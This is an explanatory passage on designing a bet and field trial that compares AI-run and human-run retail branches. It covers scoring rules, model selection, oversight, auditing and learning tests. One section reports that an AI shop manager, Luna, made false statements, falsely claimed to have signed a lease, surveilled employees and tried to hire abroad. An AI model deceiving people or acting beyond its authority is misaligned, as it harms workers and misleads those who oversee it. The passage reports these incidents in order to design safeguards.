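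Ana and Ben have to choose K before either reveals a forecast. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* warns that, under a similar formula for yes-or-no bets, a bettor who can scale up the stakes afterwards profits from lying. If Ben could restore the payment to $20,000 per unit of D after his false forecast, he would expect $8,000 again. The cap slightly weakens the incentive for honesty, because errors beyond it cost nothing extra.

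The method extends to larger groups. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on a mechanism in which people stake money on their forecasts and each does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

A market could also set the strike. In 1988 the University of Iowa ran one in which each contract paid 2.5 cents for every percentage point of the presidential vote that a candidate won. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that in the last week before four elections, such prices missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. The chain's staff would know a lot about its branches, but anyone who worked in one of the 120 shouldn't trade, because they could affect the result.

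### Scoring a whole forecast

The payout uses only one number from each person. Ana and Ben could also write down how likely they think each value of D is, so that the result tests their confidence as well as their best guess.

A scoring rule turns such a forecast and the actual result into a number. It is strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe, which, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, encourages them to be careful and honest. For a quantity like D, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

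score = average of |X − D| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the result, and the second adjusts for the forecast's spread. Lower scores are better. All the forecasts in this table are bell curves.

| Forecast | Score if D = −0.5 | Score if D = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident sceptic (−0.5, standard deviation 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
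| Cautious sceptic (−0.5, standard deviation 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Optimist (+0.1, standard deviation 0.35) | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A more confident sceptic does better if right and worse if wrong. Stating a standard deviation below 0.18 would be overconfident, because luck alone makes D that uncertain.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that this rule favours results near the middle of a forecast, however unlikely the forecaster thought them. Suppose Ana thinks AI will either fail badly or do well, so her forecast has one hump around −0.9 and another around +0.3. A result of −0.3 gives her a better score (0.24) than +0.3 does (0.32), though she considered +0.3 about 45 times as likely.

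The logarithmic score avoids this problem. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. But the penalty for one overconfident forecast has no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so Ana and Ben should choose a rule before the trial. A single result is also weak evidence of who forecasts better in general, so they might forecast several quantities, such as staff turnover and the number of branches that lose money.

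### Which AI?

The contract should specify the model's settings as well as its name, because both affect performance. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), models competed with three simple programs to sell configurable products to 24 simulated customers. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without reasoning and $1,936 at high reasoning effort.

Instructions can matter even more. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a simulated company staffed by AI agents. With explicit guidance to think about the long term, the company took in about $31,000 and made a gross profit of $3,645 before advertising. Without that guidance, it took in under $200. Head office should therefore give its human and AI managers the same written strategy.

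Ben picks the model, its settings and the scaffold, since he has the strongest reason to choose well. He deposits a complete record of them a month before the trial. Wang and colleagues similarly fixed each model's version, prompt and settings in their football simulation, FM-Bench, and recorded the settings with every result.

If Ben had to keep the same model all year, the trial would end up testing an old product. But a newer model isn't always a better manager. In the trial by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 earned up to $2,976, while its successor, Opus 4.7, earned at most $1,492. Ana and Ben could allow one upgrade after six months if the new model beats the old one in a simulation. They also need to name a substitute in case the developer withdraws the model.

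The 60 AI managers are not allowed to share notes during the year. An ordinary employer would probably let them, but then one good or bad idea could spread to every branch at once, and the standard error of 0.18 would greatly understate the uncertainty.

Repeating the same bet later would help test the claim that AI's limits are permanent. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson of Andon Labs guessed in June that AI was about two years from being able to run something like Walmart, and five years away in health care. A second trial in 2028 would show whether he was right about shops.

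### Human help and the law

The AI managers need people for physical work, and these helpers can easily start making decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a workable rule from the company's seven vending machines. The agents made all the business decisions, and people helped with ordering and physical tasks only when an agent asked, for a fee. In the branch trial, helpers would do what the AI asked, log it and charge for their time. They would not be allowed to remind it of a forgotten policy, as Andon Labs did when its shop manager, Luna, failed to act on an employee's lateness. The human managers could buy the same help at the same price.

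A person must also be legally responsible for each branch. Luna claimed to have signed its shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. In the branch trial, the chain would remain the legal employer, as Andon Labs is at its shop, and three people would each take legal responsibility for 20 AI-run branches. Each person would be paid $120,000 a year, or $6,000 per branch. They would record every veto and could veto only illegal or dangerous decisions, because rejecting merely foolish ones would make them managers themselves.

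Such an arrangement can satisfy a strict regulator, since Andon Labs' café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but an inspection doesn't catch everything. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about the shop, surveilled its employees, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. PYMNTS traces the hiring attempt to a contractor website's drop-down list of countries, so it was probably accidental.

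The contract should penalize fraud more heavily than an honest mistake. Fines and refunds count against the branch even if they arrive in the six months after the trial, so Ana and Ben settle the bet only when those months are over. For deliberate or reckless law-breaking, the judges also cancel any profit from it and deduct two standard deviations from the branch's score. One such deduction at an AI-run branch lowers D by 0.033 and costs Ben about $667, and he loses his whole stake if all 60 AI managers commit the same fraud.

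### Stopping early, auditing and judging

A trial with real staff and customers needs an independent monitor who can stop it. If the monitor stops it because one group's managers are causing serious harm, whoever bet on that group loses their full stake. If the trial stops for a reason unrelated to the managers, such as the sale of the chain, Ana and Ben settle the bet on the results so far if at least six months have passed, and cancel it otherwise. Neither may stop the trial because the early results look bad.

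The branch trial also needs a rule for failed branches, so that a manager cannot limit losses by getting sacked. In FM-Bench, a manager who goes out halfway through keeps only 28 per cent of a positive score but all of a negative one. In the branch trial, if the chain has to take over an AI-run branch, the branch stays in the AI group. For each remaining month, it is given its own recent monthly result or the average of the worst tenth of all 120 branches, whichever is lower. Otherwise a competent rescuer would improve the AI's score. The same rule applies to the human group if head office has to step in.

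An auditor examines the same number of messages, contracts and payments from every branch and interviews staff and suppliers in both groups. Ana and Ben each name one judge, and those two choose a third. To avoid the arguments over wording that earlier bets caused, the judges decide only a short list of questions, such as whether a helper gave forbidden advice or a manager knowingly broke the law. They rule before anyone tells them D and, where possible, without knowing whether the manager was a person.

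### A cheaper first stage

A chain would take a large risk by starting with 60 real branches. If Ana is right, the AI managers will cost it $50,000 per branch, or $3 million in total. New shops would cost even more. Bloomberg reports that Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month to lease its San Francisco shop, and at that price the rent on 120 shops would be $10.8 million a year.

Ana and Ben could therefore start with a simulation in which 60 experienced branch managers and 60 copies of the AI each run a company. Paying the managers $100 an hour for ten hours each would cost $60,000, and the AI runs would add about $16,000 at CEO-Bench prices. The organisers should tie part of the managers' pay to results, so that the managers try as hard as they would at work.

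The existing simulators would need changes. An agent in CEO-Bench runs its company by writing Python code and database queries, which would turn the contest into a programming test for most shop managers, so the human players would need a dashboard that shows the same information. FM-Bench already has a version that people can play on the web. Its designers also create new simulated worlds from a secret number and reveal the number only after a round closes, so nobody can prepare for a particular world. Both sides should get a practice run.

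How well someone manages a simulated team may predict how well they manage a real one. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) found in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* that people who led AI agents well also tended to improve the performance of human teams. Nobody has shown that this holds when the leader is also an AI, and an AI might be unusually good at directing other AIs.

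If the AI trails by 0.7 standard deviations or more, enough for Ben to lose his whole stake, the chain would be unwise to continue. Otherwise it could try Petersson's suggestion of a "shadow copy", an AI that makes decisions alongside the real managers without carrying them out. This would reveal gross errors, such as an order for 6,000 napkins, but it would not show whether unusual decisions were good, because nobody would see their results.

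### Does the bet test how efficiently AI learns?

The main bet hardly tests sample efficiency, because an AI manager could win by using what it has read about other shops or lose for reasons unrelated to learning. To test that, the organisers have to make some of the managers' knowledge out of date and see how much new experience they need to adapt.

On a random date between the fifth and eighth months, head office changes something in 30 of the 60 branches in each group without announcing it. For example, it could swap the online delivery areas of two similar branches, so that each has about as many potential customers as before, but with different tastes. Because the change is arbitrary and local, general knowledge of retail helps less than it would in, say, a recession. All 120 branches still count towards D, because coping with change is part of management.

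Ahmed and colleagues tested models in this way. After the first 30 rounds, 12 of the 24 customers swapped their preferences for two product features, at different times and without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned fastest before the change, raising their share of sales by 46 and 40 percentage points. Afterwards, their shares fell by an average of 19 points and did not recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fastest. A manager's early results may therefore poorly predict how it will handle surprises.

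The researchers measured each model's recovery against its earlier peak, which somewhat exaggerates the damage because a peak is partly due to luck. The branch trial would instead compare changed branches with unchanged ones in the same group.

The bet should also distinguish preparation from learning. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company whose finance chief can take only one major action a month, either closing the books or trying to raise money. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so a manager who waits for a crisis acts too late. A manager with plenty of spare cash would hardly suffer from a surprise, even if it learned nothing. *NovelGym* (2024), a testing system for AI agents, records the initial drop in performance separately from the time an agent takes to adapt and the level it finally reaches.

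Time can be measured in several ways. *NovGrid* (2022) counts an agent's interactions with its surroundings, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) distinguishes this count from the amount of computation. In a shop, the nearest equivalent to this count is the number of orders since the change. Counting days would favour busy branches because they handle more orders per day, and counting tokens would measure how much the AI thinks rather than how much experience it has.

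Suppose the swap costs a branch $2,000 a week compared with the unchanged branches. The branch counts as recovered once its loss stays under $400 a week for four weeks. If the typical human manager recovers after 3,000 orders and the typical AI after 12,000, people are four times as sample-efficient at this task. The organisers should compare medians and count branches that never recover as the slowest, since an average of the successful branches would leave out the failures.

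With 30 changed branches in each group, the trial could detect only a large difference. If one standard deviation in the number of orders needed is about a factor of two, the trial would reliably detect a difference only if one group needed at least about 1.7 times as many orders as the other. A clear result would apply only to learning on the job. It could not show that AI's original training was efficient, which the word counts already make hard to believe.

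### Managers who use AI

Most employers will also want to know how well human managers do with AI help. The chain could add a third group of 60 branches whose managers use the same model and scaffold but make the final decisions. If it has only 120 branches, it could put 40 in each group, which would raise the standard error of each comparison to about 0.22.

Alibaba has run a similar experiment on a simpler job. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the company randomly selected 647 customer service workers in August 2024 and had some of them supervise an AI agent while still handling conversations unsuitable for it themselves. The trial covered 680,676 conversations in 17 days. Alibaba paid the supervisors for each conversation whether or not the AI handled it, so they had no financial reason to keep work from the AI.

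Wang and colleagues think people and AI may complement each other in management too, because the beginners who played FM-Bench had strengths that the models lacked. They did not test a person and an AI working together.

The third group makes the human group harder to define. Many managers already use chatbots, and the chain cannot easily stop them from consulting one on their phones. If managers in the human group do this secretly, the comparison will understate what AI adds. The chain could block AI on company devices and run an anonymous survey at the end. Or it could let the human group work as usual, which would suit an employer but make the trial a worse test of unaided human ability.

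### What would each result mean?

Ana and Ben should write down what they expect before the trial starts.

| Measurement | Ben's prediction | Ana's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI minus human managers (D) | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Orders needed to recover from the surprise, AI ÷ human | About 1 | 4 or more |
| Human managers using AI minus AI alone | 0 to +0.1 | +0.5 or more |

The results could partly support each of them. If the AI managers win overall but need four times as many orders as people to recover, Ana is right that they learn less efficiently but wrong that this keeps them behind. If they recover as fast as people but still lose overall, slow learning is probably not the reason.

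One possibility is that the AI lacked authority in practice. In *MiniCorp*, a quality agent could find defective goods but only the supply chain agent could hold them back, and the two exchanged about 1,300 messages, mostly to request holds and report on them. If this happened in the branch trial, the logs would show the AI identifying a problem early and then waiting for somebody else to act. AI managers with the same formal authority as human managers would still have less in practice if suppliers or head office took a week to answer them but answered the humans within a day.

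An AI with poor memory would instead correct a mistake, then repeat it weeks later, after the relevant record had dropped out of its context. Once the bet has settled, the organisers could replay some of these decisions with the missing record restored to the model's context. If the model now decides correctly, its memory or scaffold was at fault, but if it repeats the mistake, better notes won't fix the problem.

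Staff resistance would show up mainly in work that depends on people. The AI might match human managers at pricing and ordering, which it can do alone, but do worse with rotas, displays and customer service. Staff might also carry out fewer of its instructions, even sensible ones, or leave sooner. However, vague instructions could produce the same pattern, so someone has to ask the staff whether they understood the instructions.

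An experiment in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) suggests a cleaner test. The researchers told participants that an AI manager would award a bonus to the best player, but chose the winner at random and explained this afterwards. The chain could secretly draw the winners of a small bonus by lot and have human and AI managers announce them. If staff considered the choice less fair when an AI announced it, the quality of the AI's decisions could not be the reason.
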